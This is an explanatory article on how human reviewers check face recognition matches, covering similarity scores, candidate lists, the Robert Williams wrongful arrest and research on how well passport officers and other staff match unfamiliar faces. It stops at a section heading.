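# Human review of face recognition matches: accuracy, bias and the limits of oversight

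## How a face search reaches a human reviewer

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to confirm or find out who a person is. Border agencies, passport offices and police forces use it, and in most of these settings a member of staff looks at the photographs the software has paired or ranked and makes the final decision about whether they show the same person. Agencies commonly treat this review as a safeguard against the software's mistakes. How well it works depends on how accurately people compare strangers' faces and on which faces the software shows them.

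*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review of the field by the US National Academies, describes one of the first systems, which Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues built in the mid-1960s. In this "man-machine" system, as Bledsoe called it, a person marked landmarks on each photograph by hand, and a computer then compared 20 distances between the landmarks. Today the computer makes the comparison first, and a person then checks the result.

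### From photograph to similarity score

A modern algorithm works in three steps. A detector finds the face in the photograph, then crops, straightens and resizes it. A neural network, trained on many varied photographs of many people, converts the crop into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator then computes a single number, the similarity score, from two templates. Each template can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training moves templates of the same person closer together and templates of different people farther apart, and the score reflects the distance or angle between two points.

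The crop is often only 112 or 256 pixels on a side, too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. A person looking at the original photographs may therefore see a scar or a mole that the algorithm never processed. The National Academies point out that a mark visible in one photograph and missing from the other can establish that the faces belong to different people. This is one solid reason to expect a reviewer to add something to the algorithm's comparison.

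Each developer uses its own scale for similarity scores. Some scales run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100, from 2 to 3 or from 0 to 19,000, so a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the faces match. A low score can mean that the photographs show different people, or that they show the same person but one is badly out of focus.

The system's owner sets a threshold, and the software declares a match whenever a score exceeds it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate, the share of different-person comparisons that pass, but also makes the software miss more true matches. Noyes and Hill illustrate this trade-off in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching* with a weak example system. When its threshold lets through 10% of different-person pairs, the system wrongly rejects 13% of same-person pairs. It wrongly rejects 30% when the threshold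 lets through only 1% of different-person pairs, and 53% when it lets through 0.1%.

### One face against one: the border gate

Verification, or one-to-one comparison, tests a claim of identity. An automated passport gate checks that the passport's chip is genuine and compares a live picture of the traveler with the photograph on the chip. If the similarity score clears the threshold and no other check finds a problem, the gate opens. Otherwise the traveler goes to an officer. Noyes and Hill report that guidelines from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, allow such gates to accept at most 0.1% of impostors and reject at most 5% of genuine travelers.

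The officer who handles referrals has to decide whether a traveler is the person in the passport, and mostly sees people the gate has rejected. The officer can clear a genuine traveler whose appearance has changed, and can confirm that a rejected impostor is an impostor. An impostor whom the gate accepts gets no second comparison unless someone monitoring the gates happens to notice. An agency that wants human reviewers to catch false matches therefore has to send them the pairs of images the gate accepted too.

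### One face against many: passport fraud and police searches

Identification, or one-to-many search, starts without a claimed identity. The software compares the probe, the photograph of the person to be identified, with the templates of every photograph in a gallery. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that identification needs a higher threshold than verification to keep the same protection against a false match, because each search involves so many comparisons.

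A passport office can run such a search to find an applicant who already holds a document in another name. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by White and colleagues based on this kind of search. The software picked the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of more than a million, and a staff member compared them with the probe. The reviewer has to decide whether any of the eight is the applicant, and for an honest first-time applicant the right answer is no.

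Police searches are similar but use worse photographs and return longer lists. In the trial that Noyes and Hill describe, South Wales Police had its software return the 200 most similar custody images. Such systems usually run without a similarity threshold. The software sorts the gallery by similarity score and returns the top *k* photographs, where *k* is fixed in advance, and the reviewer works through this candidate list.

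Investigators have a reason to search without a threshold. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) searched a gallery of 12 million people with one heavily blurred photograph, nearly every algorithm failed to find the right person, but one ranked the true match 16th and another ranked it 42nd, according to the National Academies. A strict threshold would have discarded both results. Even a name at rank 42 is useful to a detective with no other lead, provided that someone can tell it from the 41 wrong names above it.

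The drawback is that the software fills the list with the *k* highest-scoring photographs whether or not the right person is in the gallery. A target-absent list, one that does not contain the person in the probe, can look just like a target-present list, and the software does not indicate which kind it has returned. Every search for a person outside the gallery returns only wrong candidates, so the software alone has a false positive identification rate of 100%.

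The reviewer can pass over the right person or choose a wrong one, either because the right person is absent or because a lookalike seems the better fit. The reviewer cannot recover a target whom the software left off the list. The National Academies calculate that a reviewer who wrongly accepted only 1% of different-person pairs would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of accepting at least one face from a list of 50 strangers. This calculation simplifies by treating the 50 judgments as independent and equally hard, although the software has selected these faces for their likeness to the probe. Even so, an error rate that would be tolerable at a passport desk becomes serious on a long list.

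### The Robert Williams search

Court records from Detroit document one police search in unusual detail. In October 2018 a security camera filmed a man who stole five watches from a shop. Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police. In March 2019 the state police's search produced the name of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, and police arrested him in January 2020. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the case page of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face recognition match.

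The fullest account of the search is *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023). King, a biometrics researcher, wrote it for Williams's side, but the figures below come from police documents and sworn testimony. The gallery held about 49 million photographs, including driver's license, state identity and arrest photographs and some from the prison service. The system ran two algorithms over this gallery, and each returned a list of 243 candidate photographs, 486 in all. Later accounts, including that of Argueta and colleagues, describe only one list of 243. Williams's photograph ranked ninth on one list, and none of his photographs appeared on the other.

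The two lists were not equally trustworthy, because one came from an outdated algorithm. The list that included Williams came from a new algorithm made by Rank One. The other came from an NEC algorithm that Krystal Howard, a manager at the state police, called "antiquated". In the *Videotaped deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023), she recalled that the agency had never paid for updates to it. She also said that it sometimes returned no list at all, possibly because it could not locate the points of the face. An empty result from such a system therefore need not mean that the person is missing from the gallery. A third search in the Williams case, of an FBI database, returned nothing, and King thinks the poor probe image is the most likely reason.

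Jennifer Coulson, the examiner who ran the search, described her usual method in the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). She goes down the list one photograph at a time, comparing the corners of the eyes, the parts of the nose, the borders of the lips, the ears and any marks. She expects to find the person among the first 25 or so if the probe is sharp, but typically continues to about 150 if it is poor. She could not say how many photographs she examined in this search, and the file does not show the number because she wrote up only comparisons that produced a lead.

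The probe probably could not support such a comparison. Coulson herself rated it "poor". She marked eight of the 13 features on her form as wholly or partly hidden, mostly by the thief's baseball cap, and found the other five, the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair, broadly consistent with Williams. King estimates that the thief's eyes were only 17 to 20 pixels apart in the image. The computer scientists Klare and Jain proposed a scheme in 2010 in which a face with fewer than 30 pixels between the eyes shows skin tone, sex and general appearance, while moles and freckles need more than 75. If King's estimate is right, "consistent" could mean little more than that the two men were of the same general type.

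A supervisor then checked the match with less information than the first reviewer had. The supervisor received the probe and the one photograph of Williams, without the rest of the list, and approved the match within four minutes. Reviewing a single pair was something like a passport check, and it left out facts that should have raised doubt. The algorithm had ranked eight photographs above this one. The matching photograph came from an expired license, while Williams's current license photograph, also in the gallery, appeared on neither list. Nobody knew whether the thief was in the gallery at all. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the report sent to Detroit detectives also left out the similarity score and the other candidates. The report did carry a prominent warning that it was an investigative lead and not a positive identification.

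### Reviewers, examiners and super-recognizers

Coulson's job title was digital image examiner, and she had taken courses in feature-by-feature comparison from the FBI and a private company. But professional guidelines assign the screening of candidate lists to a different role. According to Edakoth and colleagues, the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidance for forensic face comparison, calls people who check an algorithm's candidate lists "facial reviewers." Reviewers work fast, and many have had little or no training.

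A facial examiner is a specialist with extensive training who compares two faces feature by feature, often over hours or days, and may testify about the result in court. A super-recognizer has exceptional natural ability with faces, shown by tests or a record at work, and may have no training. Agencies use these titles inconsistently, so readers learn little from a claim that "a trained examiner" checked a match unless they also know what the person did and for how long.

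### Measuring a reviewer's accuracy

Researchers usually test these groups with pairs of photographs. About half the pairs show the same person twice, and the rest show two different people. A hit is a correct "same person" answer, and a false alarm is a "same person" answer to a pair showing different people. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who always answers "same person" has a hit rate of 100%.

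Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, separates ability from leaning. It assumes that every pair gives the reviewer some impression of likeness, that same-person pairs give a stronger impression on average, and that the reviewer answers "same" whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate:

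d′ = z(H) − z(F)  
c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1.

In an invented example, one reviewer scores 84% hits and 16% false alarms, which gives d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0, meaning no bias toward either answer. A second scores 93% hits and 31% false alarms. The z values are about 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is again 2, but c is −0.5. Both reviewers tell faces apart equally well, but the second requires less likeness before saying "same person". The second reviewer therefore gets nine more hits in every hundred same-person pairs, but also 15 more false alarms in every hundred different-person pairs, which in a police search would mean 15 more innocent people wrongly judged to match.

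Real reviewers can instead lean toward rejecting matches. Edakoth and colleagues gave 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had scored as highly similar. On the easiest set, the volunteers accepted 67% of same-person pairs and 8.5% of different-person pairs. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.81 and a response bias (c) of 0.46, where a positive c indicates a tendency to answer "different". Some of that caution may come from the test, in which three in four pairs showed different people and "not sure" counted as "different".

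Reviewers may rate on a scale how confident they are that two images show the same person. Each cut-off on that scale gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and AUC is the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

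For candidate lists, a hit means choosing the right person from a target-present list, and a false alarm means choosing anyone from a target-absent one. A reviewer can also choose the wrong person when the right one is on the list. Pair matching has no equivalent error, so a d′ measured on pairs does not by itself predict how the same reviewer will do on a list of 243.

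## Why people misjudge photographs of strangers

Experiments show that people's skill at recognizing faces mostly covers faces they already know. Most people can pick out a friend in a blurred snapshot, which makes the skill seem more general than it is. In 1999, Burton, Wilson and colleagues tested recognition in *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*, using clips from a cheap security camera at the door of a university psychology department. Volunteers watched the clips, then looked at good photographs and rated how sure they were that each person had appeared. Students taught by the filmed lecturers were very accurate. Students from other departments and 20 police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service did poorly.

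The researchers then hid the lecturers' heads or bodies, or disrupted their gait, and tested more students who knew them. Recognition fell sharply only when the head was hidden, which showed that the students had been using the face, even at that quality.

### Errors on good photographs

That experiment relied partly on memory, whereas a reviewer has both photographs on the screen. People still make many errors when they don't have to remember a face. Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999), in *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, showed people a still of a young man from high-quality video together with ten studio photographs, and asked whether he was among the ten. He was there half the time. All the pictures were taken on the same day, only minutes apart according to White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*.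 Even with full-face views, good light and no time limit, about 30% of answers were wrong, whether or not the man was present. When he was always present and viewers only had to pick him out, they were still wrong about 25% of the time.

Seeing the stranger in person does not help either. Megreya and Burton (2008), in *Matching Faces to Photographs*, had volunteers stand beside a screen that showed ten faces. Viewers picked the right face about 70% of the time when the volunteer was among the ten, and wrongly picked someone about 35% of the time when the volunteer was not. They did no better than viewers who saw a still image of the same volunteers. When viewers compared one live person with one photograph, as at a passport desk, they were right about 85% of the time.

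In a study published in 1997, Kemp, Towell and Pike tested this kind of check in a real supermarket. Six experienced cashiers examined credit cards bearing a color photograph two centimeters square, and 44 undergraduates played the shoppers, according to Times Higher Education. Burton and colleagues report that the cashiers caught only 36% of fraudulent cards when the photograph showed someone who resembled the shopper, and 66% when there was no particular resemblance. Times Higher Education reported that the cashiers also turned away many genuine cardholders. Six cashiers are too few to establish exact error rates, but because they made both kinds of mistake, stricter cashiers would have refused more honest customers.

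*The Glasgow Face Matching Test* (Burton, White and McNeill, 2010) gives a firmer baseline for how accurately people match strangers' faces. The researchers photographed volunteers with two cameras about 15 minutes apart and made 168 pairs, half of them showing the same person. Three hundred members of the public judged an average of 89.9% of the pairs correctly. They accepted 92% of same-person pairs as matches, and wrongly accepted 12% of different-person pairs. On a short version, made of the 40 pairs that had caused the most errors, 194 new volunteers averaged 81.3%.

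These scores are close to a best case. Each different-person pair used the most similar face in a database of about 300 people, and a search of millions of photographs can find much closer lookalikes. The same-person pairs also didn't show how people's appearance changes over months. The Kent Face Matching Test pairs a passport-style photograph with a less controlled student card photograph, taken an average of 8.8 months apart. Untrained viewers averaged 66% on its short version (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025, *Peepers & Pixels*).

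In *GFMT2*, White, Guilbert and colleagues (2022) made the Glasgow test harder and more realistic by varying head angle, expression and distance from the camera. In *Normative face recognition ability test scores vary across online participant pools*, Popovic, Dunn and colleagues (2025) found that people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored about 10 percentage points lower on the new test than university students or people recruited through Prolific, a rival service.

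### One face, many photographs

People misjudge photographs of strangers because photographs of the same person differ so much. Expression changes a face within a fraction of a second, and aging changes it over decades. Health and blood flow alter the skin, and lighting, lens and resolution alter the picture. Someone who does not know the person has to judge whether the differences between two photographs come from changes like these or from the photographs showing different people.

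In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) asked 20 British students to sort 40 printed photographs from the internet, 20 of each of two Dutch celebrities, into one pile per person. The students did not know the two women or how many people the photographs showed. They made a median of 7.5 piles, with a range from 3 to 16, and none of them made two. Dutch volunteers who knew the celebrities made a median of two piles from the same photographs, so the photographs were good enough to identify the women.

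The result has held up in larger groups. *Normative data for two challenging tests of face matching under ecological conditions* reports that 181 people who took a similar card-sorting test perceived an average of 7.4 identities.

On average, the British students each put the two women in the same pile less than once. Their typical error was to sort pictures of one woman into several piles, as if they showed different people. In a police search, that error would mean passing over the right candidate. But the two celebrities were not chosen for looking alike, whereas a face recognition system selects candidates who resemble the person being searched for. A reviewer who accepts that one person can look very different from one picture to the next will find it harder to dismiss a resemblance between two strangers.

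The sorting task is far easier when viewers know how many people the photographs show. *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* (Bindemann and Hole, 2020) describes an experiment in which viewers who knew in advance that there were only two people sorted the cards almost perfectly. A reviewer working through a candidate list doesn't know how many different people it contains.

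Standardized photographs reduce some variation, but they do not guarantee a good likeness. Jenkins and colleagues asked students to rate 480 photographs of British celebrities on a seven-point scale of likeness. Photographs that would have met passport rules averaged 3.92, compared with 4.23 for the rest. Celebrities mostly appear in public smiling, which may account for part of the difference.

### Why familiarity helps and exposure does not

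People who know a face have seen it tired, laughing, badly lit and from the side, and have learned what stays constant. One theory is that the brain stores something like an average of these views, in which temporary differences cancel out. Bindemann and Hole report that computer systems recognize faces more reliably from averaged photographs than from single ones.

The same research explains why seeing thousands of strangers does not produce this skill. Each face varies in its own way, so learning the range of one face reveals little about the range of another. Bindemann and Hole describe an experiment in which people looked for a target among 30 faces. They were right about 50% of the time when they had one photograph of the target, and about 90% when they had six. The gain did not carry over to other targets. A cashier who sees a hundred thousand customers once each does not learn how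 any of their faces varies. This fits the poor results of the police officers in Glasgow and the finding, which White and colleagues cite, that passport officers matched faces no better than students did.

People rarely discover in daily life that they misjudge strangers' faces. Someone who fails to recognize a stranger they met the week before assumes that this is a new person, and nobody corrects the mistake. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that this is one reason people underestimate how much the same face can vary, and that another is that they recognize friends too easily to notice the variation.

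People may not match strangers' faces with the same skill they use for familiar ones. Megreya and Burton found no correlation between how well people matched familiar faces and how well they matched unfamiliar ones. The best predictor of performance on unfamiliar faces was performance on upside-down faces, which people seem to treat as patterns. Scores on the Glasgow test also correlate more strongly with matching line drawings of objects (r = 0.42) than with remembering faces (r = 0.29).

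Reviewers should therefore see more than one photograph of a person where more exist. The supervisor in the Williams case saw only one. Reviewers also need to be told that the extra photographs show the same person, because Bindemann and Hole report that additional images help only when viewers treat them as showing one person.

### Years, childhood and race

A passport photograph can be in use for up to ten years, and police galleries hold even older pictures. White and colleagues cite research in which a gap of more than a year between photographs raised errors on adult faces by 20%.

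Children's faces are harder to match than adults' because they change faster. Michalski, Heyer and Semmler (2019), in *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children*, cite an earlier study in which practitioners scored 92% on pairs of adults and 74% on pairs of children. For their own study, they drew 23,760 pairs of children's photographs from a government agency's files and tested 120 of its facial reviewers. They used an algorithm to suggest pairs of different children and kept those that looked alike. Average accuracy was 81.8%, but it ranged from 59% to 95% depending on the child's age and the years between the pictures. Pairs that included an infant were among the hardest.

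Reviewers accepted same-person pairs about equally well at any interval up to ten years between photographs, but became worse at rejecting pairs of different children as the interval grew, noticeably so beyond seven years. A likely explanation is that reviewers expect a child to change and so attribute differences between two children to growth. If so, longer intervals make them more lenient and so more likely to accept a child presented under another's passport.

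People also generally find faces of their own race easier to tell apart, which psychologists call the other-race effect. *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, from the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society, summarizes a University of Notre Dame study that compared algorithms with 4,000 people. In that study, the viewer's race, the race of the face and the viewer's natural ability all strongly affected accuracy.

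The size of the other-race effect in a reviewer's work is harder to establish. Merino and colleagues describe a test by Jeckeln and colleagues in which 105 untrained people, about half of them Black and half White, compared pairs of Black faces and pairs of White faces. Median accuracy was between 56% and 64% for both groups. The scores were low largely because an algorithm had selected difficult pairs, so they do not isolate the effect of race. Psychologists often attribute the other-race effect to having seen fewer faces of the other group. If they are right, exposure teaches people which features distinguish faces within a group, but not how a particular stranger's appearance varies.

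Poor cameras can add to the problem. Keval and Sasse, whose work Merino and colleagues also summarize, tested 80 people on stills from security video. Participants said that the eyes, nose and mouth were unclear in the worst stills, particularly on darker skin, and that they relied on the outline of the head instead.

### Low resolution

Merino and colleagues tried to find the resolution at which human matching fails. They took police mugshots of Black and White men and shrank one photograph in each pair until the pupils were 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels apart. They chose hard pairs, like those in a candidate list. Each pair showed either two different men whom an algorithm scored as similar or one man in two photographs that it scored as dissimilar. One hundred untrained students and university staff had about 15 seconds for each of 320 pairs and answered "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably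 yes" or "yes". The certainty score counts a definite answer as 1, a "probably" as a half and "unsure" as 0.

| Pixels between pupils | Correct, all pairs | Correct, same person | Correct, different people | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% |

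Accuracy fell by almost half from the top row to the bottom, while viewers' certainty fell by less than nine points. Viewers also answered faster on the coarsest images, taking about 4.5 seconds instead of 5.8. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an image is clear enough to base a decision on.

Scores at or below 50% need careful interpretation because "unsure" never counted as correct. A certainty of 70.7% means that at most 29.3% of answers were "unsure", so at 5 pixels at most about 51% of the definite answers were correct, no better than guessing. At 10 pixels, the same calculation gives a range of 51% to 66%, so viewers may still have been picking up a little information.

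King estimated that the image in the Williams case had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Near that resolution, these viewers were right about 58% to 64% of the time. The Michigan examiner had training and more time than they did. But the mugshots were evenly lit and showed people facing the camera, while the thief wore a cap.

Training does not make up for missing detail. In a study by Norell and colleagues that Merino and colleagues summarize, forensic experts' accuracy fell from at least 94% on the sharpest images to between 45% and 54% on the poorest. ArcFace, the algorithm that had selected the mugshot pairs, classified at least 95% of them correctly at every resolution down to 10 pixels, so even images shrunk that far held information that people could not extract. At 5 pixels, ArcFace's accuracy was 27%, lower than that of the human viewers.

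### Differences between reviewers

Individual scores vary widely. On the full Glasgow test, they ranged from 62% to 100%, and the weakest quarter of participants made at least 24 errors in 168 pairs. Neither age nor sex predicted the score. *UNSW Face Test* reports results for 22,776 people who took a much harder test online. Their scores averaged 62% and ranged from 41% to 93%, with super-recognizers at the top.

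These differences are fairly stable. People who did well on the first half of the Glasgow test tended to do well on the second half (r = 0.81). UNSW Sydney's *Glasgow Face Matching Test 2 (GFMT2)* reports a correlation of 0.77 between scores taken a week apart on the short form of the newer test. An agency can therefore learn something useful by testing the staff who will review matches, and Burton, White and McNeill proposed the original test for selecting personnel. But individual scores still vary noticeably between sittings, so a difference of a few points on one short test is a weak reason to prefer one reviewer to another.

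## Passport officers and others who check faces for a living

Most of the people in these experiments had never compared faces for a living. Passport officers do it every working day, so White, Kemp and colleagues expected them to make fewer mistakes. Their study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office.

The officers' main job was to decide whether applicants were entitled to a passport. They compared people at the counter with their photo-ID, and compared photographs with each other to process renewals and to look for people who had applied twice. They had done this for an average of eight years and seven months, and some for more than 20 years. All but three had taken a short course in comparing faces part by part.

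### Live applicants in Sydney

Thirty officers took the first test at their own desks on a normal working day, while 34 students playing applicants walked from desk to desk. Each student handed over a card with a five-digit number. The officer typed the number into a laptop, which displayed either a photograph of that student or one of a similar-looking student of the same sex. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph showed the student.

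The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the false photographs and wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine ones. These pooled rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.6 and a criterion (c) of about −0.24, a slight bias toward accepting.

In some ways the test was easier than the officers' real work. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each lookalike from a very mixed group of 17 students. Someone who buys or borrows a passport can look for a closer match, or change their hair to fit the picture. About half the photographs showed a lookalike, which probably made the officers more suspicious than they are at work.

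The 14% error rate applies only to impostors, though The Conversation's *Passport staff miss one in seven fake ID checks* sets it beside the more than 12 million international passengers who passed through Sydney Airport in a year. The error rate for genuine travelers was 6%, and staff who rejected that many would stop about 2,000 international passengers a day. Officers at a busy border could hardly do that, so they probably accept weaker likenesses than the Sydney officers did in the test. If so, they also let through a larger share of impostors.

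### Photographs two years old

The researchers had no comparison group for the live test because the applicants could not come back for a second test. Two years later, 21 of the applicants sent in a new picture, taken with a phone or webcam, and a scan of the photograph on their current passport or driver's license. The researchers paired each new picture with the same person's photograph from the first experiment, with their official photograph, or with the equivalent pictures of a lookalike. Twenty-seven passport officers, ten of whom had taken the live test, and 38 students each judged 84 pairs at their own pace.

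Together, the officers and students wrongly rejected 29% of same-person pairs and wrongly accepted 11% of different-person pairs. The officers took much longer to decide but were not significantly more accurate overall than the students. They did better in one of the four conditions, when a new picture and an official photograph showed the same person.

The rate of wrongly rejected matches was far higher than the 6% in the live test. White and colleagues note that an ID photograph becomes less like its owner over time but no more like anyone else, which would explain why the errors were mostly false rejections. The photograph's age may not account for the whole increase, since the second test also replaced a live person with a homemade snapshot.

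Thirty officers also took the short Glasgow test and averaged 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the public, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The officers' accuracy varied widely. Some made no errors, while a sizeable share scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%.

Length of service did not explain these differences. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.24 in the live test, close to zero in the photograph test and −0.11 on the Glasgow test. None of these correlations differed reliably from zero. Samples of about 30 officers cannot rule out a weak benefit from experience, but studies of other occupations have used much larger samples.

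### Notaries, bank tellers, bouncers and police

In the United States, notaries confirm the identity of people who sign property deeds and powers of attorney, and can be legally liable for mistakes. In *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, Papesh (2018) tested 848 notaries, 67 bank employees and 35 students online. They judged whether 30 pairs, each a mock driver's license and a separate photograph, showed the same person. In the same-person pairs, the second photograph was about 18 months newer. Sensitivity, a measure of how well people distinguish matches from mismatches, was 1.87 for the students, 1.77 for the bank employees and 1.70 for the notaries. Papesh calculated that these results were about 12 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did.

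Neither years in the job nor the number of IDs checked each week predicted accuracy. Older participants did slightly worse, and because they had usually worked longer, their age could have hidden a benefit from experience. Papesh therefore compared professionals aged 30 to 50 who checked no IDs in a typical week, fewer than ten, or more than ten. The three groups were equally accurate, although the busiest group had only 39 people, and ten checks a week is very few for a passport officer.

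Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson tested people who said they checked IDs as bouncers, bartenders, police officers, security guards, or border or airport staff (*When experience does not promote expertise*, 2021). In the largest of their three experiments, 1,462 people judged 100 pairs, each showing a video of someone turning their head beside a passport photograph. Neither the bar staff nor the security staff were better than the public at telling matches from mismatches. Among 403 professionals who checked IDs in their current job, years of experience, days of training and minutes spent checking per shift did not reliably predict errors on matches or mismatches.

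That study provides less evidence about border officers than about other staff, because only 38 of its 317 security workers were in border patrol or airport security. Lander, Bruce and Bindemann (2018) report in *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* that German federal police at airports also made many errors and varied greatly in ability. The police officers who watched the Glasgow security video had done poorly too. The supermarket study tested only cashiers, so it cannot show whether practice helps. White and colleagues found in 2015 that passport staff who checked about 60 software-generated candidate lists a day were no better at that task than students.

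Some studies do find that professionals compare faces better than novices. Weatherford and colleagues cite *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019), in which 204 staff of an Australian government agency, with an average of seven years in the role, outperformed 42 novices. Their lead was modestly larger on harder tests. But the novices were recruited through Mechanical Turk, whose users scored low on the newer Glasgow test, so a weak comparison group may explain some of the staff's lead.

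In *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, Ng (2024) gave 28 professionals and 28 novices an algorithm's advice on each pair of faces. When the advice was right, the professionals were correct 95% of the time and the novices 88%. When it was wrong, the professionals had no reliable advantage. Seventeen of the professionals were specialist facial examiners and only three were facial reviewers, so the advantage they had when the advice was right may not extend to ordinary staff.

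The broadest count of the evidence, *Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* (White, Towler and Kemp, 2021), has the same problem. It reviewed 29 published tests comparing professionals with novices, and 12 of them showed no significant difference. The other 17 do not show that practice usually improves accuracy, because the 29 include tests of facial examiners and police super-recognizers, who consistently beat novices.

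### Why practice may not help

The Psychonomic Society's *When experience does not lead to expertise* contrasts ID checking with refereeing soccer and tasting wine, where experience does seem to help. It suggests that Papesh's professionals had plenty of practice but no training in a particular skill. A lack of training cannot be the only reason experience fails to help, since 46 of the 49 Sydney officers had taken a short course.

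Another explanation, from White and colleagues, is that staff seldom learn whether they were right. An impostor who gets through will not reveal the mistake, so the officer cannot tell a wrong acceptance from a right one. In Weatherford's survey, only 97 professionals reported getting any feedback on their ID checks. Employers cannot easily give feedback during real checks because nobody else knows the right answer either.

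The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. None of these studies followed officers who received feedback for years alongside others who did not. Weatherford and colleagues told some participants after every pair whether they had been right. In their largest experiment, this feedback changed how readily people accepted a match but did not make them better at telling faces apart, though a hundred pairs may be too few to learn from. Towler and colleagues note that facial examiners receive feedback from senior colleagues along with mentoring and extensive practice, so feedback may work only as part of a longer apprenticeship.

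Officers also meet few people they know are impostors. Nobody knows how many impostors pass through the UK border undetected, according to Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*. An officer who almost only sees people carrying their own passports gets constant practice in accepting people who have changed since their photograph was taken, but hardly any in spotting an impostor who resembles the photograph. Papesh suggests that this may teach staff to tolerate too much difference between a face and a photograph.

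Weatherford and colleagues expected bar staff to do better than security staff, because bar staff probably see more fake IDs, but they did no better. This is some evidence against the idea that officers simply need to meet more impostors. However, a fake ID used in a bar may well carry its owner's real photograph, and checking one like that gives staff no practice at spotting a mismatched face.

Some staff may mainly be practicing checking documents rather than faces. In the same survey, professionals who used digital aids at work wrongly accepted different-person pairs about 12 percentage points more often than those who did not. The aids ranged from tools for checking watermarks to software that compared faces with mugshots. Weatherford and colleagues suggest that such tools may draw attention away from the face, but employers might also give them to staff who were already worse at matching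 faces.

All the findings on length of service come from comparing different people at one point in time. If the best officers leave for specialist units, those who remain could perform no better than new recruits even if each had improved. Towler and colleagues recommend following the same staff over time, which would show whether individuals improve with experience.

Agencies could also hire people who are already good at face matching. An employer who doesn't test applicants for this skill should expect roughly the range of ability found in the general public, and the Sydney scores fit that pattern. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) reports that most police officers who operate Italy's national face search system are not experts in face matching.

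White and colleagues recommend aptitude tests for recruits, and their data partly support this. Among the 28 officers who took both tests, those with higher Glasgow scores tended to catch more false photographs in the live test (a correlation of 0.43). They were no better at accepting genuine ones, probably because nearly everyone did that well. Each officer saw only about 13 false photographs, so a single mistake changed an officer's score by seven or eight percentage points. A longer live test might show more clearly how well the Glasgow test predicts performance at the counter.

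### Documents, conversation and behavior

An officer at a counter can inspect the document, ask questions and notice if someone is nervous. Tests that use only two photographs might therefore overstate how many impostors get through.

The Sydney live test answers part of this objection, because the officers had a real person in front of them and still accepted one in seven false photographs. But White and colleagues deliberately removed behavior as a clue. The students could not see the laptop screen and did not know whether the photograph on it showed them, so they had no reason to act differently when it showed someone else. The test therefore measured how well officers match a photograph to a person who is present, but not how many more impostors they would catch by talking to people.

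Inspecting the document helps if someone has forged it. If an impostor carries a lookalike's genuine passport, every security feature will be in order, so the officer must rely on the face or on what the person says and does. Placing a photograph on an identity document can even make the face harder for people to match, according to research described in *Bad news for passport control* (Fradera, 2016).

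The supermarket cashiers had a physical card to check and talked with the shopper in person, but they still missed most lookalikes. The students who played the shoppers risked little, so they may have been calmer than real fraudsters.

Papesh describes a 2008 case in which a group of fraudsters murdered a 75-year-old art dealer in Palm Springs, and a notary then accepted ID from a man who did not match it. The group used the resulting power of attorney to take about $200,000 from the dealer's accounts. The face check had failed, but the notary had also taken a fingerprint for his journal, and it eventually led to six convictions. One case cannot show how often conversation exposes an impostor.

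People who review face recognition results often lack such evidence. In the Williams case, for example, the Michigan examiner had only photographs and could not question anyone.

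## Forensic facial examiners and their measured accuracy

Forensic facial examiners also work from photographs alone, but they must document the reasons for their conclusions. The *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed standard from the US Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), distinguishes such an examination from two quicker kinds of work. An assessment is a fast check, for example at an immigration counter, and often leaves no record. A review takes more care and typically produces leads for investigators, as the Michigan search did in the Williams case.

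### The steps of an examination

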